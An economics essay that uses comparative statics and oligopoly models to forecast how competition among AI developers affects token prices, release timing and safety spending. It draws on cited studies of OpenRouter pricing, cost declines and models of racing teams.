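# Comparative-statics forecasts of AI prices, release timing and safety spending under competition

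## How a comparative-statics forecast is made

Comparative statics is a method in economics for working out how an outcome changes when one condition changes and everything else stays the same. An economist builds a model of a market, finds where the market settles, changes one condition, finds where the market settles now, and compares the two results. Economists were already using the method with supply and demand diagrams in the 1870s, and John Hicks and Paul Samuelson gave it its mathematical form in books published in 1939 and 1947. More recently, economists have applied it to AI developers, the firms that train AI models and sell access to them.

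The forecasts here mainly concern price, release date and safety spending. Price usually means the token price, which is what a buyer pays per unit of text that an AI model reads or writes, typically quoted per million tokens. For release dates, the main question is whether a developer puts a model on the market now or tests it for longer. Safety spending is the money, data and computing power that a firm uses to make accidents and misuse less likely. Each forecast has the form "if this parameter rises, that outcome falls". A parameter is a condition that the economic model takes as given, such as the number of competing firms, the price of computing power or the size of a fine.

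Competition makes the forecast harder because each developer's best price depends on its rivals' prices. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

### Two firms choose how safe to be

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and each picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1, where 1 means no accidents at all. Call one firm i and its rival j. Firm i earns

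V[1/2 − a(sᵢ − sⱼ)] − (L/2)(1 − sᵢ)² + c·sᵢ·sⱼ

The term in square brackets is firm i's market share, and V is the value of the whole market. Equally safe firms get half each. A firm that is safer than its rival loses customers, because in this model safety work makes a product slower or more restrictive, and a sets how many it loses. If a is 0.6, a lead of 0.1 in safety lowers the firm's market share by six percentage points. The middle term is liability, the part of the harm from accidents that the firm has to pay for. It is zero at full safety and rises at an increasing rate as safety falls, and L sets its scale. The last term is a benefit that depends on both firms being safe. For example, hospitals might not buy AI from anyone while accidents are in the news. For now, c is zero, so this benefit disappears.

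Firm i takes its rival's safety as given and chooses its own most profitable level, called its best response. As the firm raises safety, it loses sales at a rate of aV and saves liability at a rate of L(1 − sᵢ). It keeps adding safety until the two rates are equal, at sᵢ = 1 − aV/L. With L = 2, V = 1 and a = 0.6, that is 0.70. Firm j makes the same calculation and also chooses 0.70. This is the equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing its safety level alone.

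If the parameter *a* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, perhaps because customers have become quicker to switch to the more capable product, the same calculation gives 0.60. The forecast is therefore that both firms cut safety when being safer loses them more customers.

After the cut, each firm still sells to half the market, but its liability bill rises from 0.09 to 0.16 and its profit falls from 0.41 to 0.34. If the firms coordinated to maximise their combined profit, both would choose full safety and earn 0.50 each, which is the joint-profit benchmark. They do not reach it on their own because, with a at 0.6, a firm that cut its safety to 0.70 while its rival stayed at 1 would earn 0.59. Economists call this kind of equilibrium a race to the bottom, since all the firms cut safety although all would be better off if none did.

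The direction of the forecast comes from the minus sign in front of *a*. Someone who thinks buyers prefer safer products would use a plus sign, and both firms would then choose full safety. Determining which sign is right for AI requires evidence about buyers, not just algebra.

### When one firm's choice changes another's

With c at zero, firm i's best response does not depend on what firm j does. Firm j's choice certainly affects firm i's profit, because a less safe rival takes some of its customers, but it leaves firm i's most profitable level of safety where it was. Let c be 0.2 instead. With a at 0.6, firm i's best response becomes 0.7 + 0.1·sⱼ, so it wants to be a little safer when its rival is safer. The general solution is

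s* = (L − aV)/(L − c)

which gives 0.78 when a is 0.6 and 0.67 when a is 0.8. The drop is now 0.11 instead of 0.10.

The extra 0.01 comes from the firms reacting to each other. Suppose each firm first responds to the rise in a as if its rival's safety would not change. Each cuts safety by 0.10, from about 0.778 to 0.678. Because its rival is now 0.10 less safe, each firm then cuts by a further 0.01. That prompts another cut of 0.001, and so on, until the firms settle at 0.667.

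Choices that reinforce each other in this way are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm does more or less of something, its rivals want to do the same. If rivals want to do the opposite, the choices are strategic substitutes. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced both terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983). They classify choices by how a firm's action changes its rivals' marginal profit, the gain from doing slightly more. Whether the action reduces a rival's total profit does not determine the type, as the case with c at zero shows.

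If c is negative, the firms' safety efforts are substitutes. This could describe developers who can copy each other's safety research, so that each has less reason to do its own when the other does a lot. Each firm again starts by cutting 0.10, but then restores a little of the cut because its rival has become less safe.

| c | How the choices interact | Safety at a = 0.6 | Safety at a = 0.8 | Fall |
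|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Complements | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| 0 | No interaction | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| −0.2 | Substitutes | 0.636 | 0.545 | 0.091 |

These differences are small because c is small. Reactions can matter much more, especially for profits. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) repeats a numerical example from Bulow and his coauthors in which two firms each sell 50 units in a shared market and earn 3,750 each. One firm then gains access to a second market, where the price is 55. Its costs per unit rise with its total output, so it sells 8 units there and cuts its sales in the shared market to 47. The rival responds by expanding to 51. If the rival had stayed at 50, the firm would have earned about 3,769, slightly more than before. After the rival's reaction, it earns about 3,722, which is less than its original profit.

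Published models of AI contain substitutes too. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer selling AI access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The developer invests in safety and bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then adds its own safety training, and finally all the agencies decide how much to sell. Tsoy solves these stages in reverse order because the value of safety to an agency depends on how it affects sales. Each agency wants a certain total amount of safety training, so it does less when the developer does more, and none if the developer does enough, but the total never falls as a result. One agency's safety training does not affect another's, at least in the approximation Tsoy uses to get a solution, which assumes that access to the AI model does not let any agency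 drive the others out.

Prices are the textbook case of complements, since a firm whose rival charges less usually wants to charge less as well. But *Multimarket Oligopoly* shows that competition in either prices or quantities can produce complements or substitutes, depending on the shape of demand. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), a survey of the theory, cites a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms' prices were strong complements and small firms' prices were not complements. Given this, I would not assume that a small company reselling access to AI models reacts to a price cut as a large developer does.

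### The general formula

The same steps work for any two identical firms whose profits change smoothly with what they do. Let x be a firm's action, t the parameter, and π₁ the firm's marginal profit from its own action. At the equilibrium x*, marginal profit is zero, because otherwise the firm would do a bit more or a bit less. A change in t disturbs that balance, and both firms move until marginal profit is back at zero. The result is

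dx*/dt = −π₁ₜ/(π₁₁ + π₁₂)

The left-hand side is how far the equilibrium action moves for a small increase in the parameter. On the right:

- π₁ₜ is the push: how much the change in the parameter raises or lowers marginal profit before anyone has reacted.
- π₁₁ is how marginal profit changes as the firm itself does more. It is negative at a best response, because each further step is worth less than the one before.
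- π₁₂ is how marginal profit changes as the rival does more. Complements make it positive and substitutes make it negative.

In the safety example, the parameter is a, the push is −V = −1, and the other two terms are −L = −2 and c = 0.2. The formula gives −1/1.8, or about −0.56. Multiplying this by the 0.2 rise in a gives the fall of 0.11 found above.

*Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) is about unemployment, but it shows most clearly what competition adds to the forecast. The slope of a firm's best response, −π₁₂/π₁₁, is how much the firm changes its action when its rival's rises by one unit. The firm's full response is its response with the rival's action held fixed, multiplied by 1/(1 − slope). With a slope of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.11, so a cut of 0.10 becomes 0.11. With a slope of 0.8, the multiplier would be 5.

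This requires a stable equilibrium, meaning that firms that start slightly away from it return to it as they keep adjusting to each other. The slope must therefore be below 1, so that each round of reactions is smaller than the last. A slope below 1 also means that π₁₂ is too small to outweigh the negative π₁₁, so the denominator is negative. The minus sign in front of the fraction cancels this, and dx*/dt has the same sign as π₁ₜ. Samuelson named this link between stability and direction the correspondence principle, and Vives and Vravosinos survey the broader theorems that cover markets with several equilibria.

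To find the direction, it is therefore enough to check whether the change makes a little more of the action more or less profitable for a firm whose rival has not moved. If it becomes less profitable, both firms end up doing less, and their reactions to each other affect only how much less. This shortcut is safe only for two similar firms that face the same change. When a change affects just one firm and the firms' actions are substitutes, the other firm moves the opposite way, like the rival that went from 50 units to 51. The shortcut is even less reliable when the firms differ. *Information Games* (2026), a model of how firms reposition themselves against rivals, also separates the response when rivals stay put from the full response. In that model, rivalry can dampen, amplify or redirect a response, depending on how far the firms' activities overlap and how appealing each firm is relative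 to the others.

### Direction and size

Forecasting the direction of a change requires the sign of one term and some confidence that the equilibrium is stable, while forecasting its size requires values for all three terms in the formula. The 0.70 and 0.60 in the example come from values of V, L and a chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, and the scale for s is also invented. The results table in Tsoy's paper therefore shows whether safety investment rises or falls with each parameter, but not by how much.

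Even with good measurements, the formula is exact only for very small changes. In the earlier case with c = 0 and a = 0.6, safety is 0.70 when L, the scale of liability, is 2. At that point, the formula gives a gain in safety of 0.15 for each unit of L. If a court ruling raises L to 4, extending the formula in a straight line predicts that safety will rise to 1, but solving the model again gives 0.85. The forecast gets the direction right but overstates the gain by a factor of two, because each increase in liability adds less safety than the previous one.

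The direction of an effect can also depend on market size. In Tsoy's model, adding competing businesses lowers total safety investment when there are few of them and raises it when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe switches sign at a critical market size. Forecasting that risk therefore requires knowing whether the market is above or below that size.

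A comparative-statics forecast assumes that everything else stays the same, which is easy to forget when looking at data. Suppose a rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while L rises from 2 to 3. Safety rises from 0.70 to 0.73, but it would have risen to 0.80 if a had stayed at 0.6. The increase in a therefore lowered safety, as forecast, though an observer who saw only the two safety levels might conclude that the forecast had failed. The forecast compares safety with what it would otherwise have been, which nobody observes directly.

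### Two equilibria and the time between them

The method works a little differently for release dates, because a developer often faces a yes-or-no choice. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let each of two firms either release in the first of two periods or test first. A small change in a parameter may then have no effect unless it crosses a threshold at which a firm switches from waiting to releasing. The economist therefore works out the range of conditions under which early release is an equilibrium and checks whether changing the parameter widens that range. In this model, a larger first-mover advantage widens the range. First-mover advantage is the extra market share a firm keeps because it released before its rival.

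The two periods in that model are part of the game, and the firms plan around them. They do not measure how long a real market takes to move from an old equilibrium to a new one, and comparative statics cannot predict this. The rounds of cuts in the safety example, 0.778 to 0.678 to 0.668, show one way firms might adjust. With substitutes, the same process takes safety below its new level before it partly recovers, so a measurement taken midway would overestimate the lasting effect. Vives and Vravosinos describe a result for complements in which, if a change makes every firm want to do more, a wide range of adjustment rules lead to an equilibrium at least as high as the old one. They do not specify how many rounds this takes or how long each round lasts. If the parameter a changes again in the meantime, the two firms may never reach 0.667.

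## Cheaper rivals and falling costs: forecasts of token prices

Token prices are the easiest outcome to check because sellers publish them. The basic forecast is that they fall when more firms compete and when models become cheaper to run. A short formula gives both results, but other assumptions can weaken or reverse them. These are posted prices that any buyer can pay, unlike the fees that the developer in Tsoy's model negotiates with each business customer.

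### The oligopoly price formula

Suppose n developers sell similar models, and each decides how many tokens to sell. If developer i sells a quantity qᵢ, it gets a price of

pᵢ = 1 − qᵢ − g × (its rivals' total sales)

On this scale, nobody buys at a price of 1 or more. The parameter g, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the models are. At g = 1, buyers see no difference between them, so an extra token from a rival lowers developer i's price as much as an extra token of its own. At g = 0, each developer has a market to itself. Producing a token costs every developer the same amount, c, mostly for computing power.

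A developer earns pᵢ − c on each token. If it sells slightly more, it gains that margin on the extra tokens but lowers the price of the qᵢ tokens it was already selling. The gain and the loss balance when qᵢ = pᵢ − c. Since the developers are identical, they all sell the same quantity q, and the price equation becomes p = 1 − q − g(n − 1)q. Replacing p with c + q gives q = (1 − c)/(2 + g(n − 1)), and therefore

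p = c + (1 − c)/(2 + g(n − 1))

The fraction is the markup over cost, and it shrinks as n rises, provided that g is above zero. Pass-through, the part of a change in cost that shows up in the price, is 1 − 1/(2 + g(n − 1)). With c = 0.2 and g = 0.8, the results are:

| Number of developers | Price | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
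| 10 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Going from two developers to five lowers the price from 0.49 to 0.35. Each developer sells less, but total sales rise from 0.57 to 0.77. Later entrants lower the price by less. The third developer lowers it by about 0.06, and the sixth to tenth together lower it by about 0.07. The joint-profit benchmark is 0.60, the price developers would charge if they coordinated, however many of them there were.

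Entry also makes prices fall further when costs fall. A single developer lowers its price by half of any cost saving. With two developers, a fall in c from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the price by 0.064, and with five it lowers the price by 0.081. When entry and cheaper computing arrive together, the share of the price drop attributed to each depends on which is counted first. Moving from two developers with a cost of 0.2 to five with a cost of 0.1 lowers the price by 0.213. Entry accounts for 0.132 of this if it is counted first and 0.148 if it is counted second.

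Developers reach 0.35 if they adjust one at a time, or only part of the way. If all five adjusted fully and at the same moment, the market would never settle. Quantities are strategic substitutes, and with five developers the reactions are strong enough that each round of corrections would be 1.6 times as large as the last.

The formula omits training cost because selling one more token does not add to that cost. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compared 18 models and found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher token price, which Du interprets as partial pass-through. But models that cost more to train are usually better, and buyers pay more for better models regardless of what the developer spent. In a comparison of 12 models that held vendor and model size constant, the figure dropped to 0.13%.

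### Other assumptions, other forecasts

If developers choose prices instead of quantities and their models are identical, two developers are enough to bring the price down to cost, which is 0.20. At any higher price, either could take the whole market by charging slightly less. Adding more developers doesn't lower the price further, but any fall in cost lowers it by the same amount.

This result depends on the models being identical. If developers set prices but g is 0.8, the price is 0.33 with two developers and 0.24 with five. Entry lowers the price, as it does in the quantity model, but from a much lower starting point.

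AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* expects competition to push the price of running leading models towards marginal cost once the industry matures, because it sees the models as largely undifferentiated and cheap to switch between. This forecast is close to the identical-goods case. The argument for the quantity model is that developers have to secure data centres and chips long before they sell tokens. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that build capacity first and then compete on price can end up charging the quantity model's price.

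Capacity can also be too small for a fall in costs to lower the price. Suppose each of two developers would like to sell 0.29 but has only enough chips to sell 0.20. The price is then 0.64, and it stays there if the cost of a token falls from 0.2 to 0.1, because neither developer can sell any more. Pass-through is zero, so the developers keep the whole saving.

When chips are scarce, the effect of entry depends on whether newcomers add chips or share the existing supply. If three newcomers each bring as many chips as the first two have, the shortage ends and the price falls from 0.64 to 0.35. If five developers share the chips that two had before, the price rises slightly, to 0.66, because buyers in this model value variety. More efficient software also lowers the price during a shortage, because the same chips can produce more tokens. If each of the original two developers can sell 0.25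 instead of 0.20, the price falls from 0.64 to 0.55.

The shortage case is relevant to the current market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), a list of the research group's publications, describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply in November 2026. It also reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Such efficiency gains, which let each chip run more agents, should lower prices even if every chip is in use.

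The entry of a cheaper rival can raise the price of the best model. Suppose 100 businesses each want one unit of AI work. For 40 of them the work is difficult and worth 1.00, and for the other 60 it is simple and worth 0.60. A developer with the only model and a cost of 0.20 per unit makes a profit of 40 if it charges 0.60 and 32 if it charges 1.00, so it charges 0.60. Then a rival enters that can do only the simple work and sells at 0.20. Matching that price would leave the first developer no profit, so it charges 1.00 and sells only to the 40 businesses with difficult work. The average price paid falls from 0.60 to 0.52, while the price of the best model rises by two-thirds.

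*Price-Increasing Competition* (Yongmin Chen and Michael Riordan, 2008) models how a second product can raise the first seller's price. The second product takes some of the first seller's customers, which favours a lower price because a price cut then gives up less revenue. But the customers who stay may be less sensitive to price, which favours a higher one. The price can rise when buyers' tastes differ enough that people who value one product highly tend to value the other little.

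In the example, whether the premium price rises or falls depends on how well the cheap model does the difficult work. If its output on that work is worth 0.90 to the 40 demanding businesses, they would get a surplus of 0.70 from the cheap model, so the premium developer could charge them at most 0.30. The premium price rises only if they value that output at less than 0.60. The same entrant could therefore raise the premium price at first and lower it later, as the cheap model improves.

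### Open-weight models and their hosts

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any company with enough chips can host it and sell access, so a popular model may have twenty competing sellers. A closed model is available only from its developer and the developer's chosen partners. Comparing the two gives economists a rough test of how competition affects prices.

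In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Their price data begin in July 2023. They checked many of their findings against records of business customers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately young technology companies, so they may use models differently from a bank or a hospital.

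The number of hosts grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the newcomers served open-weight models. Over the same period, the number of organisations with models on the marketplace rose from 43 to 85. Only ten of the 85 made closed models, and that number had not changed since April. In the formula, n therefore rose quickly for hosts of open-weight models and hardly at all for closed developers.

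Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, measuring capability by a combined score from several benchmarks. With this score and other features held constant, open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones. The estimate ranges from 85% to 91% depending on which features they include. In the 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the gap at about 90%.

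If hosts sold at cost, and closed models cost the same to run, a 90% gap would mean that closed developers charge ten times their costs. Neither condition is certain. An open-weight model may be smaller and cheaper to run than a closed model with the same score, and the score may not reflect qualities that buyers will pay for, such as reliability or customer support. The direction of the gap matches the oligopoly formula's forecast, but the gap does not measure the markup.

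Open-weight prices also changed more often, with 10.5% changing in the average week, weighted by use, compared with 0.9% of closed-model prices. Developers of closed models tended to keep a model at its launch price for as long as they sold it, and often gave the next version the same price. Anthropic, for example, charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so buyers got a better model for their money.

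Hosts of the same open-weight model charged different prices, although price competition between sellers of identical goods should produce a single price. For some models, the standard deviation of hosts' prices was as much as 1.7 times the average price. Hosts run the same model at very different speeds, and faster ones charged more, but Demirer and colleagues still thought the spread surprisingly large. Each closed model cost nearly the same from every seller, usually because of a contract with the developer rather than competition.

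Open-weight models did not gain most of the market either, despite their low prices. According to Demirer and colleagues, their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up a cheap closed coding model from xAI, Elon Musk's company. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, below 30% throughout. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study based on OpenRouter's internal records, puts the share at about a third in late 2025.

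A good that is 90% cheaper and still has a minority of sales cannot be a close substitute for most buyers. Product launches also suggest that substitution between developers is weak. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models from OpenAI and Google barely fell. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a report on an economists' workshop, states that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's customers.

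This suggests that g is low between developers, at least in the weeks after a release. With g at 0.3 instead of 0.8, going from two developers to five lowers the price by 18% instead of 27%. Over a longer period, g may be higher. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on the transactions of more than 70,000 businesses, found that 52% of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. But in the Azure data from 2025, most businesses that used several models sent over 90% of their work to one.

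### Prices at the top of the market

The forecast that entry lowers prices is least accurate for flagship models. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, using sellers' pricing pages, OpenRouter and industry reports, and fitted a trend for each of three groups. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed hardly any trend. Their fitted halving time was 3.6 years, but the fit explained only 3% of the variation in price.

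Some of this flatness comes from how Du sorts the models. Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below that drops out of the group and can't lower the group's trend any further. Du also lists GPT-4, which OpenAI launched at $30, as a flagship, but uses it as the starting point for the mid-range decline to $2. With only 12 flagship prices, a few such decisions could change the result.

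Individual launches are more informative. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, because nobody could sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. That does not follow, because o1 may have cost much more to run than R1.

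OpenAI next released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10 at the end of January. Four weeks later it released GPT-4.5 at $75, about thirty times the price of its earlier GPT-4o. This matches the pattern in the example with 100 businesses, where cheap entry divides the market. GPT-4.5 could also have been priced high because it cost a lot to run, and prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

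By 2026 the price war had spread to American developers. Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot released cheap new models within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since 1 August. The effective price is the average customers pay, so it also falls when they switch to cheaper models. The same article describes companies moving to mid-range models.

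OpenAI cut the list prices of Luna, its cheap model, and of its mid-range model, but not of its most capable model, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. This fits a market where buyers with difficult work have few alternatives. It does not confirm the stronger forecast that entry by rivals raises the premium price, because that price did not change. If the most capable model became cheaper to run in the meantime, OpenAI's markup on it grew, but outsiders do not know OpenAI's costs.

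Open-weight models have competed more strongly for some buyers than for others. Chinese-built models, many of them open-weight, have handled at least 30% of the work that American companies send through OpenRouter each week since February 2026, the same newsletter reports, and they cost 60% to 90% less than leading American systems. Among the businesses in Ramp's data, only 3.6% use open or Chinese models, according to Fortune. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of work on a marketplace built for comparing models and the second is a share of businesses. A flagship developer whose customers resemble the businesses in Ramp's data has less reason to match DeepSeek's prices.

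In March 2025, the Brussels think tank Bruegel forecast stronger price competition and thinner margins for AI firms, with premium prices surviving for specialised models (Bruegel, 2025). Price competition became stronger, and some premium prices survived, although for the most capable general models rather than specialised ones. It is harder to tell whether margins became thinner, because costs were falling too.

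### How much more buyers use when prices fall

Price elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their use when a price falls by 1%. It limits how much a firm can charge. As AI becomes cheaper, buyers spend more in total if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how token use responds to price by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day. Because the model is equally capable at every host, this avoids the problem that better models have both higher prices and more users. Using 32,539 daily observations, they found that a 1% lower price went with 1.11% more tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so increases between about 0.7% and 1.5% are plausible.

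Much of this response comes from customers switching hosts. OpenRouter's software makes the choice for some of them, taking price into account. If every host cut its price by 1%, nobody would gain from switching, and total use would rise by less than 1.11%. The researchers therefore expect cheaper tokens to reduce total spending in the short run. They do not rule out a larger response over several years, as companies find new uses for AI.

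Aubakirova and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between price and use. They plotted each model's use against the average price customers paid for it and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.06, and they describe demand as relatively inelastic.

But their line runs through different models, and they do not present it as an estimate of cause and effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about $0.15, yet customers used the Claude model more. They were paying for a more capable model, so their higher usage does not mean that Anthropic could have raised its price without losing business. Differences of this kind between models flatten the line. When Demirer and colleagues held the model constant, their estimate of the elasticity roughly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.08.

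The estimates of 1.11 and 0.06 make more sense as descriptions of a particular market over a short period, in which many customers had not yet reacted to prices. Neither can be the elasticity a firm uses to set a lasting price. A firm earns most when its markup, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for its own product. In the oligopoly formula's example, this elasticity is 1.7 with two developers and 2.3 with five. At 1.11, a host would charge about ten times its cost, which is hard to believe when some sellers charge about 90% less than everyone else. At 0.06, a firm could always earn more by raising its price, because it would lose hardly any customers.

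### Separating competition from falling costs

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen steeply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on one of the benchmarks, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions called GPQA Diamond, cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

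Competition alone cannot explain much of the fall in prices. It can remove a markup only once, and in the oligopoly formula's example, going from a single developer to unlimited competition lowers the price from 0.60 to 0.20, a factor of three. A 13-fold fall from competition alone would require a starting price of at least 13 times cost, and a further 13-fold fall the next year would require one of at least 169 times cost. The cost of producing the same result must therefore also have fallen very quickly.

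However, competition can matter again each time a model reaches a new level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Engineers may also have more room to cut costs in early versions of a technology, which would produce the same pattern.

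Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark by combining archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used. Token counts matter because reasoning models can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use. The researchers then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that were cheaper or better than earlier ones.

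They separate the causes of falling prices in two steps. First, they repeat the estimate using only open-weight models. They argue that because anyone can host these models, the price should stay close to the cost of running them, so a fall in price should reflect technical progress rather than shrinking markups. Second, they remove the effect of better hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. They attribute the remaining decline to better algorithms.

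| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models only | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold a year | 4.6-fold a year | 3.2-fold a year |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold a year | 4.7-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year |

Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough estimate of competition's effect, a factor of about 1.2 a year in science and 2.5 in mathematics. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for algorithmic progress in science runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap on both benchmarks.

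The first step also works only if competition among hosts was about equally strong throughout. But the number of hosts more than tripled in the last year of the data, and they still charged very different prices for the same model. If their markups were shrinking, some of the fall that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms was due to competition, and the true figure for algorithms is below three.

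Du dates the transition from technology-driven to competition-driven price cuts to 1 May 2024. Du used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after a certain date fit the prices much better than a single line. Of all the possible dates Du tried, this one gave the strongest result, with a test statistic of 5.74 and a reported probability of 0.005 that chance alone would produce it. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, compared with GPT-4's original $30, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14.

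The reported probability is too low because it assumes the break date was chosen in advance. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes it more likely that a break will turn up by chance. In standard tables for such a search, the 5% threshold is about 5.9, so 5.74 narrowly misses it. The data also include only 16 prices before the break and 44 after it, and the later ones include those of many cheap models of a kind that hardly existed earlier.

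Even if the break were certain, its cause would remain unclear. GPT-4o was both a new technology and a price cut, and DeepSeek's model was both a new rival and a more efficient design. In the same paper, Du attributes about 104% of the cost reduction to productivity and a slightly negative share to hardware. But the productivity figure is whatever remains after accounting for hardware, so it would also include any fall in markups. Du's separate measure of efficiency treats a model's price as its input, so a developer that halved its markup would appear to have doubled its productivity. These tests therefore cannot show whether competition intensified in May 2024, though it may well have.

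### Right direction, unknown size

The price of a given capability fell as sellers multiplied and running costs fell, so the two basic forecasts were right about direction. Only the role of costs is well established, because nobody has observed the same market with the old number of sellers. The forecast that two rivals are enough to bring the price down to cost fails even for hosts of the same open-weight model. The premium-price model does better than the oligopoly formula at the top of the market, though the price there stayed the same.

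Demirer and colleagues found that during 2025 the average price buyers paid stayed near $1 per million tokens for text that models read and between about $2 and $4 for text they wrote. Customers were moving to more capable models as these became affordable. The formula holds quality fixed, so anyone who tested it on average spending per token would wrongly conclude that the price of a given quality had not fallen.

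Du estimates that market concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The fall is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. Economists had not taken such a decline for granted. Korinek and Vipra, for example, had seen strong technological and economic reasons for concern about competition in AI. However, Du had no sales figures and estimated the shares indirectly. On OpenRouter, overall concentration was fairly stable during 2025.

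A change from 2.2 firms to 4.8 is close to a change from two to five, which lowers the price by 27% in the formula's example. Over the same three years, the median price in Du's data fell by more than 98%, from about $30 to less than $0.50. Cheaper computing does not close the gap, because even if tokens cost nothing to produce, the five developers in the example would charge 0.19, only 60% less than the original 0.49.

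The reason is the straight-line demand curve. In the formula, buyers' willingness to pay stays the same however cheap tokens become, and the developers' markup depends on it. If instead the market's elasticity is 1.5 at every price and the models are identical, two developers charge 1.5 times their cost and five charge 1.15 times, whatever the cost is. When the cost falls to a hundredth of its original level, so does the price. More competition and lower costs still reduce the price, as in the original formula, but by a very different amount.

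Whether pass-through rises or falls as developers enter depends on the assumed demand curve. Going from two developers to five raises pass-through from 0.64 to 0.81 with a straight-line curve, but lowers it from 1.5 to 1.15 with constant elasticity. Choosing between the curves would require knowing how buyers respond across a very wide range of prices. The available elasticities come from small price differences between hosts on the same day, or from comparisons of models that differ in quality.

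## A change in the number of developers

Adding developers usually makes tokens cheaper. Its effect on the danger of AI development is less clear, and economists using similar methods have reached opposite conclusions. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how one developer's carelessness leads to a catastrophe, such as losing control of a very capable AI system, that would harm everyone, including the other developers.

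### The first model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

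Take the version in which no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it on average. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so

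s = μ/(en)

If μ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so a careless design is less likely to hurt it.

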